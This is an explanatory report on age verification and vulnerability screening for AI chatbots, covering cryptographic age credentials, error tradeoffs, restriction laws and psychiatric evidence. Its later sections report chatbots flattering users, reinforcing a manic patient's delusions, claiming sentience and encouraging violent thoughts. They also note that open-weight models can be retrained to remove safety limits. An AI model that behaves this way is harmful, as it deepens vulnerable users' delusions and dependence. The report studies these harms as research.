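3. When the user opens the chatbot, the company asks for proof of age and sends a fresh random number.
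4. The phone calculates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement has three parts: the phone holds a file with a valid signature from the issuer, the birth date in the file is at least 18 years ago, and the phone has the matching secret key. The phone works the random number into the proof, so nobody can copy it and use it again later.
5. The company checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It finds out that all three parts are true and which issuer signed the file, but it never sees the file.

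A phone can prove something about a file without showing the file. The method is easier to follow in a simpler case, where the phone proves that it knows a secret number *x* without revealing it. The public key is Y = gˣ, where g is a known number and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime. This makes it practically impossible to work out *x* from Y. The phone picks a random number *r* and sends the company R = gʳ. The company replies with a random number *c*. The phone then sends s = r + cx, and the company checks that gˢ equals R × Yᶜ.

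A phone that could correctly answer two different values of *c* for the same R could calculate *x* from the two answers. So a phone without *x* can prepare for at most one value of *c*, and the company will almost certainly send a different one. The company can't work out *x* from the answer it receives, because *r* hides it. Anyone could make up a convincing record of the exchange by choosing *s* and *c* first and then calculating a matching R, so the record can't contain anything useful about *x*. An age credential uses related methods to prove a longer statement. It also hides Y, because the company could otherwise recognise the same phone on its next visit.

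The most obvious limit is that the proof is tied to the phone rather than the person holding it. If a 19-year-old unlocks his phone and hands it to his 14-year-old sister, the proof will be cryptographically valid but wrong about her age. The company could check who is holding the phone by requiring a new selfie each time, but it would then be collecting images of faces again.

Privacy-protecting age credentials make lending harder to detect. A company that sees names can spot the same driving licence on 400 accounts, but it can't tell when 400 people share a credential that hides the holder's identity. Issuers can reduce the problem by tying the credential's secret key to one phone's hardware, or by giving each person a limited supply of single-use proofs. Neither measure stops an older brother from passing the check for a younger sibling.

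Any mistake the issuer made carries over to the age credential, and people without documents or a suitable phone cannot use one. The credential protects privacy only during the age check, so someone who proves their age anonymously still reveals their name to the company if they then ask the chatbot to improve their CV.

In an Australian study described by Lueks and colleagues, people in every age group felt more comfortable with tokens that confirm an age than with any other method.

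### How ChatGPT guesses

OpenAI begins with age inference, in which software predicts a user's age from the general topics they raise, the times of day they use ChatGPT, their patterns of use over time, how long the account has existed, and the age they gave. The user doesn't have to do anything, but can't see which signals led to the prediction. A maths teacher who plans lessons late at night may look like a pupil. A boy who uses his mother's ten-year-old email address and asks about mortgages for a school project may look like an adult.

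OpenAI defaults to the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age, which implies a judgement about which error is worse. If a company thinks missing a minor is *k* times as bad as restricting an adult by mistake, it should restrict any account with more than a 1/(k + 1) chance of belonging to a minor. If a tenth of all users are minors, an account the company knows nothing about has a 10 percent chance of belonging to one. Restricting that account makes sense only if missing a minor is at least nine times as bad as restricting an adult. That ratio is plausible when the danger is a conversation about self-harm, but it seems high when the teen version is withholding a gory short story.

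In January 2026 OpenAI promised that adults misclassified as minors would always have a "fast, simple way" to restore full access with a selfie. Now, according to OpenAI, only adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time. Others have to check whether their account has the option, and for a while the phone app has been showing the button to people who aren't eligible to use it. In some countries, including Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID.

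Asking for a selfie first is an odd choice if OpenAI wants people to appeal. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2024 Australian study in which about 38 percent of adults were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print to prove their age, while two-thirds were comfortable sharing an official ID card.

Teenagers can also appeal with a selfie, so the choice of cut-off matters here too. Under the bell curve described above, a cut-off of 18 would give a user aged 17½ a 42 percent chance of getting the adult version with one selfie. With a cut-off of 25, hardly any users that age would succeed, but nearly all 18-year-olds would need an ID.

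Once adults verify their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Adults who don't verify can still be wrongly flagged as minors. If the software made a new prediction every month, wrongly flagged 1 percent of adults each time, and made its errors independently, it would flag more than 11 percent of them at least once in a year. The real share would be lower, because the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same adults, such as those who use the chatbot late at night.

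### How many adults have to prove their age

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI's system at one point misclassified 12 percent of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week would get the adult version. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its software performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about industry standards, because NIST's test covers age estimates based on faces, while OpenAI's system uses the topics people discuss and the times they use the chatbot.

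The burden on adults depends on the false-positive rate. Suppose, as before, that the software wrongly flags 5 percent of adults as minors, and that ChatGPT has 900 million adult users a week, with minors making up a tenth of all users. These numbers are assumptions. The software would prompt 45 million adults to prove their age.

OpenAI could miss fewer minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then wrongly flag more adults. The next table gives estimates of how many more. They assume that the software gives each account a score, and that the scores of minors and adults form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the software misses 12 percent of minors when it wrongly flags 5 percent of adults.

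| Minors missed | Minors treated as adults | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults asked for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 5% | 45 million |
| 6% | 6 million | 10.3% | 93 million |
| 3% | 3 million | 17.4% | 157 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 31.1% | 280 million |

Halving the number of missed minors roughly doubles the number of adults who must prove their age, and each further reduction protects fewer additional minors while inconveniencing many more adults. Cutting the share of minors missed from 3 percent to 1 percent would catch another two million minors and require another 123 million adults to prove their age. Only better evidence or better software can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI has said it uses the rollout to learn which signals improve accuracy, so its actual error rates may well have fallen since the Journal's report.

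If a third of the 45 million flagged adults are aged 18 to 20, and the selfie check performs as well as Regula's algorithm with a cut-off of 25, nearly 14 million would fail it and need an ID. Others would refuse to take part. In a British poll cited by Lueks and colleagues, only 37 percent of people were willing to show proof of age for social media. If the flagged adults felt the same way about ChatGPT, about 28 million would stay in the teen version.

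How much these errors matter depends on what the adult version contains, and OpenAI has been planning to add to it. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. The plan covered only text. OpenAI's own advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed it in January 2026, warning that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it.

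In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely. According to The Decoder, it wanted to concentrate on other products, and said that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. It said the feature was still coming, but doesn't appear to have launched it since. If it did, any minor the software misclassified as an adult could reach erotic chats without deceiving anyone. OpenAI could instead keep using age prediction for access to the ordinary adult version, and require an ID or a credential only from people who want the erotica. Far fewer adults would then have to prove their age, and the teacher who plans lessons at midnight would have to do so only if she asked for erotica.

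## Whether restrictions keep people out

Premise 4 of the case for restriction, that restricting people reduces the harm, assumes that they end up spending less time with the restricted product or anything like it. But they may get around the restriction or switch to another product, often a less protected one (substitution). Even if OpenAI had a perfect age check, for example, a 15-year-old could still open a different app. Researchers have studied both responses far more closely for social media and pornography than for chatbots.

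### Australia's under-16 social media law

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The law doesn't punish children or their parents, and children may still watch videos that don't require logging in. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that the government said in June that platforms had removed more than five million accounts. But one child can have accounts on several platforms and open new ones, so we can't tell from that total how many children left.

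In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 436 people aged 12 to 16 just before the law took effect, and 408 of them again about three months later. They recruited nationally, but two-thirds of the sample lived in New South Wales. At the second survey, more than 85 percent of the under-16s had used a platform covered by the law in the past week, mostly through their own accounts.

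Barnes and colleagues' main test compared teenagers just under 16 with teenagers just over 16. Because the groups were almost the same age, much lower social media use in the younger group would likely be due to the law. The estimated difference in daily use was about 5 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 92 points lower to 83 points higher. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to the cut-off to be included. The planned sample was meant to detect a drop of about 45 points, so the study had little chance of finding a modest effect.

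The simpler before-and-after figures are more favorable to the law. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law prevented a fair amount of daily use. That is a large assumption, and the survey was small and relied on self-reports, but the figures are a reason not to read the study as proof that the law did nothing.

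*Early days, early insights* (2026), a larger survey by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from late 2025 to March and April 2026. The share with an account on a covered platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the change may be due to the time of year or to children getting older.

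About 13 percent of the children had an account before the law but not afterwards. Roughly three-quarters of them still used the platforms without one. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the law restricts accounts and a logged-out child can do less. One child complained of being able to view only "as a guest, which is limited". But among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23 to 33 percent.

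#### How hard did the platforms try?

In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, the check that teenagers most often reported was simply being asked their age. eSafety asked children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and allowed more than one answer:

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| A platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age | 50% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or above | 37% |
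| An age check got their age wrong | 18% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12% |
| A parent helped them | 11% |
| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7% |

Few of these children needed any technical skill. The Australian results are therefore mainly evidence about weak enforcement and don't show what a well-enforced age limit would do. Amrit Kaur Purba made the same point in a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*: "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one".

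Enforcement may improve. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. AdNews reports that the government also wants the power to demand evidence from the platforms and from the companies that check ages for them. Both research teams planned to survey the children again a year after the law took effect, which should be a fairer test of the law.

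Even strict checks might not overcome the social pull of these platforms. In *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 Australian teenagers four months after the law began and found that only about a quarter were complying. The teenagers said they would comply only once roughly two-thirds of their peers did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. Social pressure seems to have worked the other way with smoking, since well-connected young adults tended to quit together, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper (2026).

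This obstacle should be smaller for chatbots, because a girl who leaves one doesn't need her friends to leave with her, whereas if she leaves Snapchat she may lose touch with her whole class. But she can also switch to another chatbot immediately, without persuading anyone to join her.

### Pornography laws in the United States

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measures how adults responded to the age-check laws for pornographic websites that 25 American states have passed since 2023. It uses browsing records from about 550,000 people whose phones or computers ran tracking software from the research company Comscore. The software runs on the device, so it can record a visit even when a VPN makes the user appear to be in another state.

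In most of the states, Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked everyone, including adults willing to show an ID, instead of checking ages. XVideos and XNXX, its two biggest rivals, ignored the laws and stayed open. So the study mostly measures what happens when one very large site closes and its competitors don't.

Brown and colleagues compared how people's viewing changed after Pornhub blocked their state with changes over the same weeks in states where it was still available. They followed the effects for about two months, and divided up the time that people had been spending on the 25 most popular sites:

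| Of every 100 hours before the restrictions | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 hours | Were on sites that never restricted access |
| 30 hours | Continued on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs |
| 10 hours | Moved to sites that ignored the laws |
| 10 hours | Stopped |

The overall drop was therefore about 10 percent, but half of those hours were on unrestricted sites. Of the 50 hours that the restrictions could affect, 30 continued, 10 moved to rival sites and 10 stopped, so the restrictions eliminated about a fifth of that viewing. Covering every site might have kept people from moving to rivals, but not from using VPNs.

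These figures have several weaknesses. The tracking software missed private browsing, and 87 percent of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. The researchers inferred VPN use from the time people kept spending on restricted sites.

More importantly, all the participants were adults, but the laws aim to protect children. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect clues about minors and found two that conflict. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers might do the same. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without them, which could mean some children stopped watching.

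Search data show the same general pattern. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states that passed these laws with searches in a weighted mix of states that hadn't. Three months later, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51 percent, while searches for its main rival rose by 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs by 23.6 percent.

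These percentages don't show that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second, because each has a different starting point. A 48 percent rise for a smaller site may be far fewer searches than a 51 percent fall for a larger one. Google also infers people's locations from their internet connections, so a Texan using a VPN may be counted in Oregon, which makes the drop in Texas look bigger than it was.

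The most encouraging British figures show that visits to pornographic sites fell by 30 to 50 percent after age checks began, according to research cited by Barnes and colleagues. They also cite a surge in VPN subscriptions, of more than 1,000 percent in some cases. If the visit counts rely on location, they could have the same problem, because some British visitors may have used VPNs that made them appear to be in another country.

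#### When moving makes things worse

A restriction can reduce the total time people spend on something and still increase the harm. Suppose each of the 50 hours that the American restrictions could affect originally did one unit of harm. Afterwards, 30 hours continue as before, 10 stop, and 10 move to a new site where each hour does *r* units of harm. Total harm changes from 50 units to 30 + 10*r*, so the restriction increases harm if the new site is more than twice as harmful per hour.

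A restriction does more harm than good if the product people move to is more than 1 + (hours stopped ÷ hours moved) times as harmful per hour as the restricted one. If four hours of use stop for every one that moves, the limit is five times as harmful. Judging a chatbot restriction therefore requires knowing how much use stops, how much moves, and how much more harmful the alternatives are.

### Why age limits work better in shops

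The Australian government defended its social media law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Such limits can do some good even if many teenagers break them. Many 19-year-olds kept drinking after American states raised the drinking age. Even so, Ruth Shults and colleagues found in a 2001 review of measures against drunk driving that crashes involving the affected age groups fell by a median of 16 percent.

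Raising the age for buying tobacco to 21 also seems to have reduced teenage smoking. Needham, a town near Boston, did so in 2005, when shops in the surrounding towns could still sell cigarettes to 18-year-olds. *Community Reductions in Youth Smoking after Raising the Minimum Tobacco Sales Age to 21* (Kessel Schneider et al., 2015) compared Needham's high school students with those in 16 nearby communities. Between 2006 and 2010, the share who had smoked in the past month fell from 13 to 7 percent in Needham, and from 15 to 12 percent in the other communities. One prosperous town isn't strong evidence, but the result suggests that having to travel to the next town for cigarettes deterred some teenagers.

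Making shops obey the law isn't always enough, however, because a teenager needs only one shop that doesn't check ages, or one older friend. *The Effect of Enforcing Tobacco-Sales Laws on Adolescents' Access to Tobacco and Smoking Behavior* (1997), by Nancy Rigotti and colleagues, compared six Massachusetts communities. In three of them, officials regularly sent underage buyers into shops to test compliance. By the end, 82 percent of shops there obeyed the law, compared with 45 percent in the other three. Yet teenagers reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco, and they smoked just as much.

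Regulators could adapt these test purchases to chatbots by posing as 13-year-olds and opening accounts, as the tester in Fowler's article did. But a careless shop can sell cigarettes only to teenagers who can get to it, while a careless chatbot company in Bucharest can reach a teenager in Needham, or anywhere else in the world, at any hour.

### After Character.AI's ban

Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued, provides the nearest thing to a real test with chatbots. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In the meantime, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. From 25 November, according to eSafety, they could no longer chat freely with the characters but could still make things such as videos and stories with them.

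Some teenagers probably stayed on Character.AI by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the site, describes how easy it is to sign up with a false age and mentions anecdotal reports that young people still get in. The site's practice also varies by country. Australia's regulator, eSafety, reports that Character.AI introduced age checks there in early 2026, after eSafety demanded information about its safety measures.

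The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives after the ban, and small developers competing to supply them. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Colley described the core users as 16 to 25, "give or take".

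Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed had no age check beyond a tickbox. One popular chatbot character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Seewa AI, which Noé Campo built alone in three weeks, told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them. Campo also built a system that emails users who haven't replied for several days, with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

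The restriction may well have made things worse for a teenager who moves to a site like this. The new site has weaker safeguards than Character.AI, nobody there is likely to notice if the teenager is in crisis, and a stranger may be reading the chats. An hour there could plausibly be more than twice as harmful as an hour on Character.AI.

It is much less clear how many teenagers moved. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users when its developer spoke to the Bureau. OpenCharacter, a larger site that recruited users on Reddit and through TikTok influencers, has about 100,000, according to its founder, Minh Luong. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users. Even if every OpenCharacter user had come from Character.AI, they would be only about 0.5 percent of its users. But the Bureau also mentions large uncensored alternatives, which may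 have drawn many more teenagers.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users on Reddit, found enough discussion of moving to other platforms to analyze it as a separate topic. It also found tools that users had built to help one another move. This shows that leaving is practical and that some people are attached enough to a character to want to take it with them. It doesn't show how many people leave or how old they are.

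None of these accounts measures how many under-18s stopped using companion chatbots, lied about their age to stay or went elsewhere. Nor do they show whether those who stopped now sleep better or have lost their main source of comfort. The breakdown of hours for pornography can't substitute for this data, because a person attached to one character may respond differently from someone looking for a video.

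A good study could compare people just below and just above the age limit. Researchers could track the devices of several thousand consenting 17- and 18-year-olds and compare their use of all chatbots before and after a company restricted minors. Barnes and colleagues made roughly this comparison at 16, but with far fewer people near the cut-off and with remembered instead of recorded use. Researchers could also ask about mood and sleep, since restrictions are meant to reduce harm and not just hours of use.

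Losing access can also be painful. In the Reddit posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, users were sometimes distressed after the service changed or was interrupted. Researchers cited in the same paper recommend giving people notice, help with the transition and a copy of their conversations when a companion chatbot is discontinued. Character.AI's month of shorter sessions gave teenagers some notice.

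#### Signs that restrictions can still work

Evidence from Australia is more encouraging, because some foreign companies responded to the regulator, eSafety. According to eSafety, after it demanded information from four foreign chatbot companies in October 2025, Chub AI withdrew from the country and Chai stopped offering free chat with its companions. Requiring a subscription stops a 12-year-old who has no way to pay, although it doesn't check age.

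Second, children who lost social media accounts don't seem to have turned to chatbots instead. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, although they used messaging apps and online games more. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, between 23 and 40 percent of each age group said they were spending less time with AI companions since the law began, and only 8 to 12 percent said they were spending more. But these children had lost social media, and a teenager who has lost a favourite chatbot character is much more likely than they are to want another chatbot.

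How much a restriction takes away probably matters too. A boy using ChatGPT's teen version can still get help with chemistry and ask about a break-up, so he has little reason to look elsewhere unless he wants the role-play it blocks. If he were shut out of ChatGPT completely, he would have to find another chatbot for everything, and that one might offer the role-play as well. If so, a total ban would push more teenagers towards unprotected products than a narrow limit would, including many who had never wanted anything risky.

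### Models that run at home

Chatbots are hardest to restrict when no company controls access to them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Other people can then retrain it to remove its safety limits and share the result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes users bringing such models to OpenCharacter because the models would "pretty much say anything". Cristina López G, a researcher, told the Bureau that some users teach one another to build chatbots without any safeguards.

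To run a chatbot at home, a user installs a free program, downloads a model file and starts typing. No account is needed, so there is no sign-up step where the user's age could be checked, and the chatbot works offline once the file is downloaded. A government could order websites to stop hosting a file, but it couldn't recall the copies that people already have.

The main obstacle to running a chatbot at home is memory. A model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 4 bits, needs about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming computer can handle. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 35 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards have. A teenager's home chatbot will therefore usually be much less capable than ChatGPT, which matters a lot for chemistry homework but less for a simulated girlfriend.

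So no law can keep a determined and technically skilled 16-year-old away from every unrestricted chatbot. Most teenagers aren't that determined, and the Australian children kept their accounts mainly by doing nothing or giving a false age. But people make more effort when a site actually blocks them, as the American adults with VPNs did. The share of teenagers willing to set up a model at home could grow as the easier options disappear.

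For now, websites that host these models are probably the bigger problem, because people can use them on a phone, without special hardware. They are also easier for a government to act against. A site that charges for access, as Seewa AI does at $12.49 a month, needs a payment processor, and a regulator can put pressure on that processor even when the developer is in another country.

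## Screening adults for vulnerability

Even a perfect age check would not help a 19-year-old student who sleeps badly and tells a chatbot that he is a burden. To treat him differently from other adults, the chatbot company would have to find out that he is in trouble. It is more likely to find out than his university is, because he has told its chatbot. But very few of its hundreds of millions of users are in his position.

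### Inherent, situational and pathogenic vulnerability

Rogers and colleagues divide vulnerability into three overlapping kinds. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, needs and feelings, and from depending on other people. It varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances and may be brief or lasting. A flood makes a family vulnerable for a few weeks if they are insured and live in a rich country, but perhaps permanently if they are poor and get no help. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships and injustice, and can also come from protective policies that backfire. For example, a person with a cognitive disability may need a carer, and the carer may abuse them.

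The student could be vulnerable in all three ways. A tendency to depression would be an inherent vulnerability, and the strain of his first term away from home is a situational one. If the chatbot keeps him talking by agreeing that his friends are tired of him, it adds a pathogenic one.

Rogers and colleagues also separate dispositional vulnerability, which is only a potential for harm, from occurrent vulnerability, which is present now. Everyone could in principle starve, but few people in rich countries are at risk of it today. In September the student's tendency to depression may be only a disposition. By November he may be in danger, and by Easter, with some friends and a quieter room, he may be fine. A company would have labelled his account safe in September, and a label from November would be out of date by Easter.

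The philosopher Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers that a person can gain and lose one at a time. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, an article about excluding psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, uses Luna's account to argue against relying on a checklist of vulnerable groups. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains that a layer may do no harm until a "trigger" activates it. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, a strong drug, a break-up or a bereavement may trigger psychosis. Psychosis most often begins between 18 and 21, so the risk peaks just after a user moves from a chatbot's teen version to the adult one.

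*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He used ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then began asking it about personal matters. Within eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

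This man's risk rose and fell within a year. He would have passed a questionnaire at sign-up, and a permanent mark on his account would now be wrong. One case is not enough to establish whether ChatGPT caused the mania, since people at the start of a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal, and the illness may have driven some of his heavy use.

### How many adults are in trouble

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, 0.07 percent show signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent seem unusually attached to ChatGPT, perhaps at the expense of other people or their obligations. With a billion weekly users, these shares would come to about 1.5 million, 700,000 and 1.5 million people, though some would be in more than one group.

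The estimates are based on what people type, so they leave out anyone who doesn't mention a problem. They also include minors, and they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. OpenAI warns that the numbers may change materially, because when something is this rare, a small change in how it is measured can change the total a lot.

Hospital records give much lower numbers. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The team searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and then read the notes, according to an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial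 intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. The team also found 17 patients with psychosis whose interactions with AI were neutral, so chatbots don't always harm people with psychosis.

A similar search in Denmark covered the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, and its search terms included twenty misspellings of "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to the news site PsyPost. It found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). Both searches probably undercount, because a case appears only if a patient mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down.

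In the Vanderbilt study, 61 percent of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, so a company that excluded everyone with a history of psychosis would have missed most of them. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

The chatbot made existing symptoms worse in 64 percent of the Vanderbilt cases and rarely set off new ones. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. That timing is only weak evidence against the model, because far more people were using chatbots by then and the study covered more months after the release than before it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far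 can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### What happens in the conversations

Chat logs show more of how harm develops than medical records do. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They defined 28 kinds of behaviour and had a language model label every message. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 percent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations lasted much longer after either side expressed affection or romantic interest. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

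The study recruited only people who had already been harmed, so it can't show how often a chatbot leads someone into delusion. It also has no comparison group of satisfied users, whose chatbots may flatter them just as much.

Even people who aren't gullible could fall into delusional spirals. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. This user can still become confident of something false, even when the chatbot presents only true facts, because the chatbot selects the ones that support what the user already suspects.

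For example, a woman might think there is an even chance that a colleague is plotting against her. A chatbot gives her five true facts that fit the suspicion and leaves out those that don't. Each of the five would double the odds of a plot if she had come across it at random. If she treats them as a fair sample, her odds rise to 32 to 1, which makes her 97 percent sure. A screen for poor reasoning would pass her, even though the chatbot has misled her using only true facts.

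Newer models haven't solved the problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) had newer chatbots continue real conversations from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed behaviours linked to the spirals. In an earlier test, Elaine Shen and colleagues gave versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. Every version gave inappropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered clinically unacceptable, according to Psychiatric News. The free version, which people who can't afford a subscription have to use, was the most likely to affirm unstable thinking, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

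The best evidence on dependence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), an experiment by Fang, Liu and colleagues. They had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more reported more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with others. But participants chose how long to chat, so we can't tell whether longer use caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

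### Five ways to look for people at risk

The simplest screen is a questionnaire. Doctors often use one for depression called the PHQ-9, which asks how often the patient has thought about being better off dead or about self-harm. In a 2013 study, Gregory Simon and colleagues compared the answers of 84,418 American outpatients with their later medical records. About 4 percent of those who answered "nearly every day" attempted suicide within a year, compared with 0.4 percent of those who answered "not at all". Even so, about 96 percent of the people who gave the most worrying answer had no recorded attempt that year. New chatbot users who suspect that the wrong answer will close their account also have more reason to lie than these patients, who were seeking treatment.

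Software can instead look for signs of vulnerability in the conversation. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans active chats on Claude.ai and displays a banner with helplines when it detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. The classifier also reacts to fiction on these subjects, so a crime novelist will probably see the banner now and then, though it interrupts her only briefly.

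A single message or conversation may not show that a user is vulnerable. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a user may lose sleep, withdraw from people and drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, even though no single reply looks unsafe. Long conversations are also harder for the chatbot to handle. In Anthropic's late-2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86 percent of longer conversations.

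A company could therefore look for patterns over time. OpenAI found that its safety summaries of earlier warning signs improved ChatGPT's safe responses by 39 percent in difficult suicide and self-harm tests that ran over several conversations. New York's twelve-hour limit on recalling what users said about their health could hinder such summaries. The company could also look for sudden changes in when and how long someone chats, but a nurse who has just started a month of night shifts could show much the same change as a man who has stopped sleeping.

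Users can also report their own vulnerability. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests that clinicians discuss with some patients a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis. A patient who agrees to such a plan while well has consented to the restriction, so the plan avoids the main objection to paternalism.

Relatives may be the first to notice a change. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in treatment for psychosis whose parents saw him become more secretive as he spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. Anthropic's procedures for handling reports from users and third parties include judging how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. It needs to treat such reports with some care, since a controlling husband could use one to get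 his wife's account restricted.

The fifth method is to have users choose in advance who should hear about a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one version, in which an adult nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to assess the case within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and asks them to check in, but gives no other details from the chat.

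This design is thoughtful, but it helps only people who sign up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that, in a test, ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user. When she asked about it directly, the voice version at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

People in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts told researchers that they would like to set up such a contact while they were thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman was less sure about people who have never told anyone about such thoughts. She told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden to others. The student believes this, so he is among the people least likely to nominate a friend.

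### Seven wrong flags for every right one

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15 percent show explicit signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimates. Assume the screen flags 90 percent of those users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99 percent of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). Assume also that human reviewers check each flag, keeping 90 percent of the correct ones and dismissing 90 percent of the wrong ones.

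| | Users showing signs | Everyone else | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | |
| Flagged by the software | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Still flagged after review | 1,215 | 999 | 55% |

The software raises more than seven false flags for every correct one. For half its flags to be correct without human review, it would need a specificity of nearly 99.9 percent. Review helps a lot, but with a billion weekly users, the software would flag about 11 million people a week, and at ten minutes each the company would need roughly 47,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI can presumably manage with a small team because Trusted Contact covers only people who have enrolled, and its software may send reviewers only the most alarming conversations.

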